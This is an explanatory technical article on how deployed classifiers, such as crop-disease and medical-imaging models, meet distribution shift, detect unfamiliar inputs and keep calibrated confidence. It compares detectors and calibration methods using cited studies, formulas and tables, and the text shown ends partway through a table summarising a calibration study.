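# How deployed AI models can recognise unfamiliar conditions and signal that they are unsure

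## What does it mean for a model to be outside familiar conditions?

A machine-learning model learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs of leaves, hospital scans or text in certain languages. Its developers usually test it on other examples from the same collection, so the accuracy they publish applies only to those conditions. Once in use, the model receives data from other cameras, soils, patients and languages. Researchers call the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. They describe data from the original conditions as in-distribution and all other data as out-of-distribution, or OOD. A model tends to make more mistakes under a shift, but its users may not notice, because its confidence (the number or wording that indicates how likely its answer is to be right) can stay as high as before.

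In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to diagnose crop diseases using PlantVillage, a set of laboratory photographs from the United States with uniform backgrounds. On PlantVillage images it had not seen, the classifier scored 98.91 out of 100 on disease F1, which combines how many cases of a disease the model finds with how many of its detections are correct. On PlantDoc, a set of field photographs from India with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light, it scored 11.46. It also mostly failed to identify the crop, with F1 for that task falling from 99.39 to 23.29. A phone app using this classifier would still have returned a diagnosis for every photograph. The two sets differ in country, camera, background and lighting, so it is unclear from these scores how much each contributed to the drop.

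### Three kinds of shift

Here, x is the input (a leaf photograph or a patient's record) and y is the right answer (the disease). The target site is the region, clinic, device or language group where people are about to use the model.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a model trained on photographs of maize leaves on a grey bench might be used on a farm where the leaves appear against red soil, but the same symptoms still indicate blight. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones.

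In a prevalence shift, the diseases become more or less common but each one looks the same as before, so P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a fungus that was rare in the training photographs can become common in a wet season. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health campaigns and demographic change among the causes of prevalence shift in health care.

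A prevalence shift changes how confident a model should be, even though diseased and healthy leaves each look the same as before. Suppose a brown spot appears on 80% of diseased leaves and on 10% of healthy ones. If half the training leaves were diseased, a spotted leaf is diseased with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. On a farm where only 5% of leaves are diseased, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 30%. As Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, someone who knows the new prevalence can put it into Bayes' rule and keep everything the model learned about how the disease looks. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) identifies three stages where prevalence shift matters most: adjusting the confidence scores, choosing the cut-off that turns a score into a decision, and measuring performance.

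In a conditional shift, the same input calls for a different answer. For example, a local crop variety may have naturally mottled leaves, so a picture that meant "virus" in the training region means "healthy" in the new one. In clinics, the problem arises when definitions change. Butler and colleagues cite sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose criteria changed from markers of inflammation to markers of organ failure. An unchanged patient record can therefore carry a different label afterwards. A conditional shift also occurs when a symptom usually has a different cause in the new region. If only the frequencies of the causes differ, the repair for prevalence shift still works, but it fails when the disease looks different or the label has changed meaning. Where hospitals grade the same image by different rules, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution short of re-aligning or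 redoing the labels.

Moving a model to a new setting seldom produces just one of these shifts. The review *Multimodal Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Early Detection and Forecasting* lists light, soil, pathogens and crop varieties as varying between regions and seasons. Changes in light and soil are covariate shifts, changes in pathogens are prevalence shifts, and changes in crop varieties may be conditional shifts. In western Kenya, one team trained a satellite-based crop classifier in one region and tested it on two others. According to *SustainBench* (2021), the classifier reached an average F1 of only 0.30, even after the team corrected for changes in crop proportions and satellite features. In medical imaging, *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) tested models for six tasks, from skin conditions to mammograms, on data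 from clinical settings unlike those used in training, and found "a wide and complex variety of distribution shifts".

A new language can also cause all three shifts. Unfamiliar words and spellings are a covariate shift. There is also a prevalence shift if different illnesses are common in the community, and a conditional shift if a phrase describes a different complaint there. Butler and colleagues note that models trained on Western medical data fail to adapt to local dialects and cultural descriptions of symptoms.

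A new sensor often causes a purely covariate shift, but not always. Butler and colleagues describe an imaginary sepsis model that moves to a hospital with different monitoring equipment, where the same patient produces different readings. A given reading no longer means the same thing, which makes the shift conditional. In their example, recalibrating the measurements fixes the problem, while the usual statistical correction, reweighting the training data to resemble the new hospital's, does little good. They judge joint shifts "more common than not in healthcare". Joint shifts are also common in the datasets that researchers use to study the problem. Four of the eight image tasks in Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, combine a prevalence shift with some other change.

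The kind of shift matters because different kinds need different remedies. A prevalence shift, which is a change in the proportion of patients who are ill, can be corrected with a light adjustment to the model's outputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that this adjustment assumes no other shift is present, and can badly damage calibration if a new scanner is what changed the outputs. The two shifts are easy to confuse because a change in how images look can affect the outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence.

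### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A warning could mean that the input is unlike the training data, that the answer is probably wrong, or that the right answer is not among the model's options. The first can be true without the other two. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that can only answer "ape" or "bear". It can still correctly label an ape of a breed missing from its training data, but either answer would be wrong for a meerkat. They criticise research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for testing whether methods flag outliers when the stated purpose is to catch the classifier's errors.

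A model can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs, but it can also give a label to an input that fits none of its categories. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) tested a model that sorts leaves into "healthy" and "diseased" on 222 diseased maize leaves from a source outside its training set. The model labelled 217 of them correctly. The test set held no healthy leaves, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and a model that called every leaf diseased would have scored even better. The same model labelled an image of random noise "healthy" with probability 0.535. With two options, that is barely above chance, but an app that displays only the label would have shown "healthy".

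A model can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, that contain several objects and so fit several labels. These photographs come from the distribution the models trained on, yet the models were much less certain about them than about other images. A detector that treats uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity would flag them by mistake. It would also miss unfamiliar inputs that a model labels confidently. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs might confidently label an aeroplane that happens to share a feature that separates the two animals.

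The missing answer is probably the most worrying of the three problems for a farmer or a nurse, because the input may look ordinary. *Vision normalizing flows for the probability-informed detection of banana diseases* describes a model that sorted 7,533 photographs of other plants and general scenes into its non-banana classes with precision and recall of at least 0.997. Nobody tested it on banana diseases absent from its training data, or on drought and similar stress that leaves disease-like marks. A banana plant with a new disease resembles the training photographs far more than a street scene does, but every disease label the model can choose is wrong. Detection scores rate how far an input lies from the training data, and they alone cannot show which of the three problems a user has.

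### Calibration and ranking

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate respects. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n answers into B groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

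$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. The result depends somewhat on how one groups the answers. Roschewitz and colleagues also caution that it is sensitive to small test sets, which is a limitation for a clinic with a few hundred labelled cases.

Ranking is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ranking matters most when a model may abstain (decline to answer) or defer (abstain and pass the case to a person or another system). In the simplest scheme, the model answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off.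 Coverage is then the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those.

If a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 60 are right, the answers fall into one group and the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. Changing every confidence to 60% reduces the ECE to zero. But because every answer still has the same confidence, the scores can't be used to tell the 40 wrong answers from the 60 right ones, and any cut-off keeps either all 100 or none. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) makes the same point with a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question.

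A second model also gets 60 of its 100 answers right. It reports 95% confidence in 60 answers, of which 50 are right, and 85% confidence in the other 40, of which 10 are right.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 answers | 0.30 | 0.50 | 40%, with no better subset to pick |
| 60% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.50 | 40%, with no better subset to pick |
| 95% on 60 answers, 85% on 40 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 17% at 60% coverage |
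| The same two groups, relabelled 83% and 25% | 0 | 0.79 | 17% at 60% coverage |

The second model starts out slightly worse calibrated than the first but is far more useful, because deferring its 40 least confident answers cuts the error rate from 40% to 17%. With a perfect confidence ranking, deferring the same number would have cut the error rate to zero.

The last two rows follow a general rule. Recalibration replaces each confidence s with a corrected value h(s). If h is strictly increasing, then s₁ > s₀ exactly when h(s₁) > h(s₀), so every pair of answers keeps its order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same, as *proxymate* (2026) shows in a three-line proof. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that at any given coverage the model therefore accepts the same cases as before, with the same errors among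 them. Recalibration is still worth doing because it puts the cut-off in a sensible place. A clinic that sets its cut-off at 80% would accept all 100 of the second model's answers before recalibration, but only the better 60 afterwards.

The rule has small exceptions. Rounding confidence into a few levels creates ties and loses information. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, can slightly reorder cases when there are more than two classes. When Rabanser and Papernot tested it on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, it lowered the ECE but left the distance to a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because disagreement among networks adds information that a single score lacks.

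### Why confidence need not fall on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label, averaged over the training examples. Two models that give the same probabilities on all the PlantVillage training photographs receive the same loss even if they differ completely on photographs from India, so training does not favour the more cautious one. Training also does not encourage a model to learn features that its task does not need. In an example from Li and colleagues, a classifier can separate cars from trucks without learning anything that would distinguish a dog from both. The classifier also cannot answer "none of these", because its output probabilities must sum to one over the labels it has.

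*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a common family of networks, confidence in one class approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. These networks divide the input space into a finite number of regions and behave linearly within each. Far enough from the origin, the input stays in a single region, where the class scores grow at different rates and the gap between them widens without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. To get low confidence on unfamiliar images, Hein and colleagues had to add a separate term to the loss that penalises confidence on noise.

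In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that, in practice, wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs both tend to get lower confidence than right answers. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) offers an explanation. As inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, which is roughly the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the mix of labels in the training data, so confidence is low only if the labels were fairly balanced. If 95% of the scans used to train a medical classifier were healthy, its predictions would drift towards "healthy" with 95% confidence.

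## How can a model detect that an input is unlike its training data?

Most detectors compute one score for each input and raise a warning when the score crosses a cut-off. Developers usually set the cut-off on familiar data, for example so that 95% of familiar inputs pass without a warning. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass at that cut-off, so lower is better. AUROC here is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one.

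The numbers come from different stages of a classifier. A neural network first turns an image into features, often several hundred numbers that summarise its contents. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

### Scores from probabilities and logits

The oldest baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability. For logits f₁ to f_C, one for each of C labels, it is

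$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The score measures how clearly one label stands out from the others, and a low value triggers the warning. An unfamiliar input therefore passes if it resembles one label much more than the rest. Li and colleagues used this score, and three others based on logits, to test 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On average, over 60% of unfamiliar images passed at the 95% cut-off.

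Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the logits before softmax rescales them. Their energy score, in its simplest form, is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)}$$

The energy score, E(x), is roughly the largest logit with its sign reversed, so familiar inputs should have low (strongly negative) energy. It is related to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by log MSP(x) = E(x) + f_max(x), where f_max is the largest logit. Softmax therefore removes the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them.

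Suppose a classifier with three disease labels receives three photographs:

| Photograph | Logits | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar leaf with clear symptoms | 9, 3, 2 | 99.7% | −9.0 |
| Flower | 4, −2, −3 | 99.7% | −4.0 |
| Familiar leaf whose symptoms fit two diseases | 9, 9, 2 | 50.0% | −9.7 |

The flower's logits are all five points lower than the first leaf's. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so it gives both photographs the same confidence, but a cut-off at an energy of −6 would flag the flower. The same cut-off would pass the third photograph, where the model cannot distinguish between two diseases. Energy can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs but still be poor at predicting errors.

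The energy score fails to flag an unfamiliar input that produces large logits, and ordinary training does little to prevent this. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of training examples, but the training loss does not determine the energy of any image, familiar or not. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities, so the loss stays the same. In Liu and colleagues' own tests on a classifier of small photographs, using energy cut the average FPR95 across six unfamiliar image collections from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections.

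### Distance and disagreement

A detector can also skip the labels and ask how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis method computes the average feature vector μ_c for each label c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features normally vary and which ones vary together. For an input with features z, the score is

$$d(x) = \min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

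After dividing by the normal variation, a small departure in a feature that rarely changes counts for more than a large one in a feature that often changes. The nearest-neighbour method is simpler. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new input's features to the closest few.

Both methods depend on the network having learned features that distinguish the unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed a particular set of unfamiliar images, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions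 that worked for one set made detection of others worse, so choosing them would require knowing in advance which unfamiliar inputs the network will meet.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. (Ensembles also help with calibration, which the next section covers.) If network m gives label probabilities p_m and the average over M networks is p̄, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average uncertainty of each network}} + \;\text{disagreement}$$

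where H is entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and highest when all labels are equally likely. Suppose five networks each give 60% to blight and 40% to rust. They are unsure but agree, so disagreement is zero. If three are certain of blight and two are certain of rust, the average is again 60% and 40%, but now all the uncertainty is disagreement. The hope is that networks agree where training data constrained them and diverge elsewhere.

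Networks trained on the same photographs may not disagree about an unfamiliar input, because they can pick up the same misleading feature and make the same confident mistake. Li and colleagues add that disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They showed this with a related method that estimates the uncertainty in a network's last layer. The method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added familiar ones to the training data.

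### Training with outliers

The scores so far can use a classifier trained only on familiar data. Another approach is to show the classifier some unfamiliar examples, or outliers, during training. Outlier exposure adds a term to the loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over the labels whenever the input x′ is an outlier:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x')\Bigr]$$

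Here y is the right label and λ sets how much the outliers count. Afterwards, the developer uses softmax confidence as the detector. Energy fine-tuning instead keeps the usual loss for familiar data and adds

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\bigl[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\bigr]$$

The first part penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above m_in, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below m_out. Together they set the energy level, which ordinary training leaves undetermined. A third option is to add a "none of these" label and train the model to assign it to outliers.

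All three need outliers that resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model will later receive. *AP-OOD* (2026), which applies outlier exposure to text models, notes that such data are hard to find, so developers use a large and varied collection instead. The choice of outliers affects what the model can detect. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

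### A test on apple leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared these methods on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes: scab, rust, powdery mildew, frog-eye leaf spot and healthy. All versions used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. The training outliers were 1,600 general photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because they provoke confident mistakes. The test used three other collections, of cars, textures and flowers. Balanced accuracy in the table is accuracy on apple leaves, averaged over the five classes.

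| Method | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 1.000 |
| Energy without retraining | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 0.996 |
| Separate yes/no output per disease | 0.942 | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 0.745 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 0.847 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.212 |
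| Training on an unlabelled mixture | 0.916 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 0.847 |
| "None of these" label | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Replacing softmax with energy barely improved detection without fine-tuning. AUROC rose by 0.034 on cars and 0.002 on textures and fell on flowers, though Shah describes the change as a meaningful improvement. Fine-tuning helped much more. In one example, the fine-tuned model gave an energy of −9.4 to a diseased leaf and −1.4 to a flower that the original model had diagnosed with near certainty. Fine-tuning also lowered balanced accuracy from 0.934 to 0.923.

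The softmax AUROC of 0.415 for flowers means that the model was usually more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah gives 0.58 for the same comparison. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.415 into 0.585, so one of the figures may have the direction wrong, but both are close to chance. In the same analysis, the distance to the five nearest training images reached an AUROC of 0.81 without retraining. The original network's features already separated many flowers from leaves, but the softmax score did not capture that difference.

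Shah treats the near-perfect "none of these" label as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking, arguing that developers rarely have labelled outliers when they start. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 outliers, so the extra label looks like the best option in this table for a developer who can train from the start. The separate yes/no outputs need no outliers and let the model output "no" for every disease. Training on an unlabelled mixture of leaves and other images, which is closest to what a deployed app collects, was the hardest method to get working, and the model's accuracy fell by 20% in early runs.

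A detector with a good AUROC can still be of limited use. With outlier exposure, 85% of flowers passed at the 95% cut-off. Energy fine-tuning reduced this to 21%. But if 50 of every 1,000 photographs sent to an app were flowers, the fine-tuned detector would flag about 39 of them along with about 48 ordinary apple leaves, so more than half its warnings would be false alarms.

The larger problem is that the test used cars, textures and flowers, and left out unfamiliar apple leaves. Someone may photograph a flower by mistake, but the more serious failure is on an apple leaf from another country, or one with a disease that the model has no label for. Shah removed leaves with several diseases, and the rarer classes, to keep the task simple, but those images would have made a harder and more relevant test. The 0.952 shows that a model can learn to reject things that are not apple leaves, which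 is useful, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar apple leaves.

Outlier training could even make it harder for a model to work in a new region. When Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a classifier of everyday objects, its accuracy fell by over 10% on images that had changed in appearance but kept the same labels. Training a model to be unsure about a wide range of images can make it unsure about ones it would have got right. Shah measured accuracy only on leaves from the original collection, so the one-point drop may be different on another farm.

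### Results on medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets, using classifiers for three tasks: identifying dividing cells in tumour slides, naming instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and recognising Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Their most important category, "near-OOD", contains inputs that look similar but on which the classifier is likely to be unreliable, such as other cancers, other surgical instruments, or brains with strokes and tumours. The AUROC figures for five of the detectors were:

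| Detector | Tumour slides | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last feature layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| Softmax | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

Scores based on features did clearly better than softmax and energy, which were near chance. On ImageNet, however, scores based on probabilities and logits did better than those based on features. A hospital therefore can't choose a detector based on how well it works on everyday photographs.

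The results for one surgical instrument, the grasper, show how softmax failed. When the classifier answered "grasper" on familiar videos, its average confidence was 79%. On videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which contain different instruments, its average confidence in that answer was 94%. The unfamiliar instruments were close to the grasper in feature space, and the classifier gave that label to tools that fitted no other class.

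The winning method's score of 0.961 is less impressive than it looks, and Gutbrod and colleagues themselves warn that it may mislead. The method includes the network's early layers, which respond to colours, edges and textures, so it is very good at detecting a different scanner or stain. Most of the unfamiliar datasets differed from the training data in these ways as well as in what they showed. The method's performance dropped sharply on one set of tumour slides that came from the same scanner and institution as the training data and differed only in the type of cancer. The method also learned how much weight to give each layer partly from unfamiliar examples, which a clinic would not have.

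In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) used fetal ultrasound images to test whether detectors help a classifier decide when to abstain, which Gutbrod and colleagues did not test. The clinical task was to classify each image as a standard view of the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They also trained networks on the same images to predict the scanner model, the image type or the mother's body-mass group. For each of the four tasks, they used eight ways of measuring uncertainty, including an ensemble, and repeated each combination five times, producing 160 models.

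Uncertainty in the scanner classifier was the best warning of unfamiliar data for images from another site and from African clinics with less advanced scanners, which makes sense because telling scanners apart requires attention to texture and noise. Uncertainty in the view classifier was by far the best warning for images of other body parts from the original collection.

Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide when the view classifier should abstain, and measured its accuracy on the remaining images at many cut-offs. The view classifier's own uncertainty generally gave higher accuracy than the scanner classifier's, although the scanner classifier had been better at detecting new sites and equipment. An image from an unfamiliar scanner may still show a recognisable femur, and abstaining on it would discard a correct answer. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing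 an uncertainty measure by its detection performance if the system monitors whether incoming data have changed, and by its abstention performance if the system refers difficult cases to clinicians.

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at spotting a model's errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate the two abilities separately, although a deployed system receives a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

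### Can detection work in principle?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm that trains only on familiar data can be guaranteed to approach the best possible error rate, whatever unfamiliar data turn up later. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no algorithm has this guarantee without restrictions on the data.

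The difficulty is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. An early lesion from a new disease may look exactly like one from a known disease. If the model accepts such leaves, it is wrong about the new disease; if it rejects them, it is wrong about the known one. The better choice depends on how common the new disease is, which the training data do not reveal. Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable problem must meet. If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs and R is the error rate of a decision rule h, then for every α

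$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The left side is the lowest error that a single rule can achieve on the mixture. The right side is the lowest error achievable with separate rules for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When the two kinds of input overlap, no single rule can do as well as separate rules, so the condition fails.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. This second result applies to families of models with limited complexity, including most neural networks. Models in these families can learn ordinary classification, but in detection, a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them. They do find restricted settings in which detection is learnable, such as when unfamiliar images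 clearly differ from the training data in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that mild assumptions make detection learnable in many cases. If every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from all familiar ones, an algorithm can reject any input that is not within τ of a training example. This rule, which is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector, never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of data do not overlap and the density of either one varies smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real benchmarks may have such properties, which would explain why detectors often work. But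 they also strengthen one of the negative results by showing that a lack of overlap is not enough on its own, even with no limit on the number of examples. In a good feature space, a car is probably far from every apple leaf, but a new leaf disease may be close to the known ones, so these guarantees may not cover the inputs that a farmer most needs the model to detect.

Li and colleagues object that the common scores measure doubt about the label or unusual features, not whether the input came from a different distribution. They argue that modelling the familiar data directly doesn't solve this either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a model of familiar data doesn't provide the numerator. In one of their tests, detection improved steadily as they made the model of the familiar data worse.

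Larger models narrow the gap only slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best result any feature-based detector could reach. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC on a difficult test was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and practical detectors did considerably worse.

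Some apparent detector failures are caused by faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The model had been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar class, so the detector was right to treat it as familiar. After removing the class and retraining the model, Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.911. But even across 19 corrected tests, no detector without access to labelled unfamiliar examples matched a classifier that had it, which separated unfamiliar from familiar inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00.

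A better detector would help in some cases but not others. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, applied a similar check to five tasks. In two, the features held a weak signal that the detectors missed on average. In the other three, even a classifier trained on labelled unfamiliar examples scored about 0.5, so the model would need different features before any detector could work. Training also affects detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of the same network and found that detection first improved and then declined as the networks became more accurate. A developer who retrains a model for better accuracy should therefore test its detector again.

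The best practical reply to the critics is that a detector can be used alongside other checks, so it need not catch every unfamiliar input. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found that detectors for patient records catch obvious cases but struggle with subtle shifts. Predictions were still less accurate for out-of-distribution patients in both intensive care and fall prevention, so a flag can help identify riskier predictions. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested two checks together on recordings of brain activity. The system answered only if a detector accepted the recording and the model's calibrated probability of being right was at least 60%. Using both checks gave the best accuracy, whether the recordings were all familiar or a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar. The unfamiliar recordings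 were artificially altered versions of familiar ones, which are an easier test than recordings from a new hospital. The second check also relies on the model's probabilities being accurate, and a change of equipment or patients can make them inaccurate too.

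## Do confidence scores stay accurate when the camera, scanner or place changes?

Neural networks are often overconfident even on familiar data, so developers commonly correct their confidence after training. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes as the simplest and fastest method and often the most effective. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

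$$\text{confidence}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it, but neither changes the model's answer. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the model did not train on.

Suppose a leaf classifier gives logits of 4, 2 and 0 to "blight", "rust" and "healthy". Its uncorrected confidence in blight is 87%. If only 67% of such answers in the calibration set are right, the best temperature is 2, which turns the logits into 2, 1 and 0 and the confidence into 67%. In another region, perhaps only 45% of such answers are right. The best temperature there would be about 6, but the app still uses 2 and displays 67%, because its calibration set came only from the first region.

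In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration gets worse under dataset shift even where accuracy partly holds up, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tested 15 pretrained image networks on sorting white blood cells into five types, with a simple classifier trained on each network's features. The training images all came from one collection, and the test images came from three others made with different equipment, including a smartphone attached to a microscope. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.004 on the original collection to an average of 0.348 on the others, mostly because the classifiers were confidently wrong. Fitting a temperature on the original collection reduced this only to 0.315, because the classifiers were already well calibrated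 there and the fitted temperature was close to 1. Fitting a temperature on each new collection reduced the ECE to 0.070.

A temperature fitted on familiar data can also make calibration worse under new conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures on clear satellite images and applied them to cloudy ones. For one model under moderate cloud, the ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections of this kind helped under mild image corruption, but under severe shifts they sometimes left calibration worse than no correction at all. This can happen if a model is underconfident on familiar data. The fitted temperature is then below 1, so it raises confidence on all images, including those the model gets wrong.

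### The Imperial College study

The broadest comparison of remedies is the one by Roschewitz and colleagues at Imperial College London, who trained 420 models on eight tasks. Many earlier studies relied on artificial blur and noise, but this one used shifts that occur in practice:

| Task | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | One scanner model | Five other scanner models and another image type |
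| Diabetic eye disease | A collection from the US | Collections from India and France, with other equipment |
| Chest X-rays, healthy or diseased | One collection | Another, with different scanners, patients and disease rates |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |
| Wild animals | Some camera locations | Other locations |
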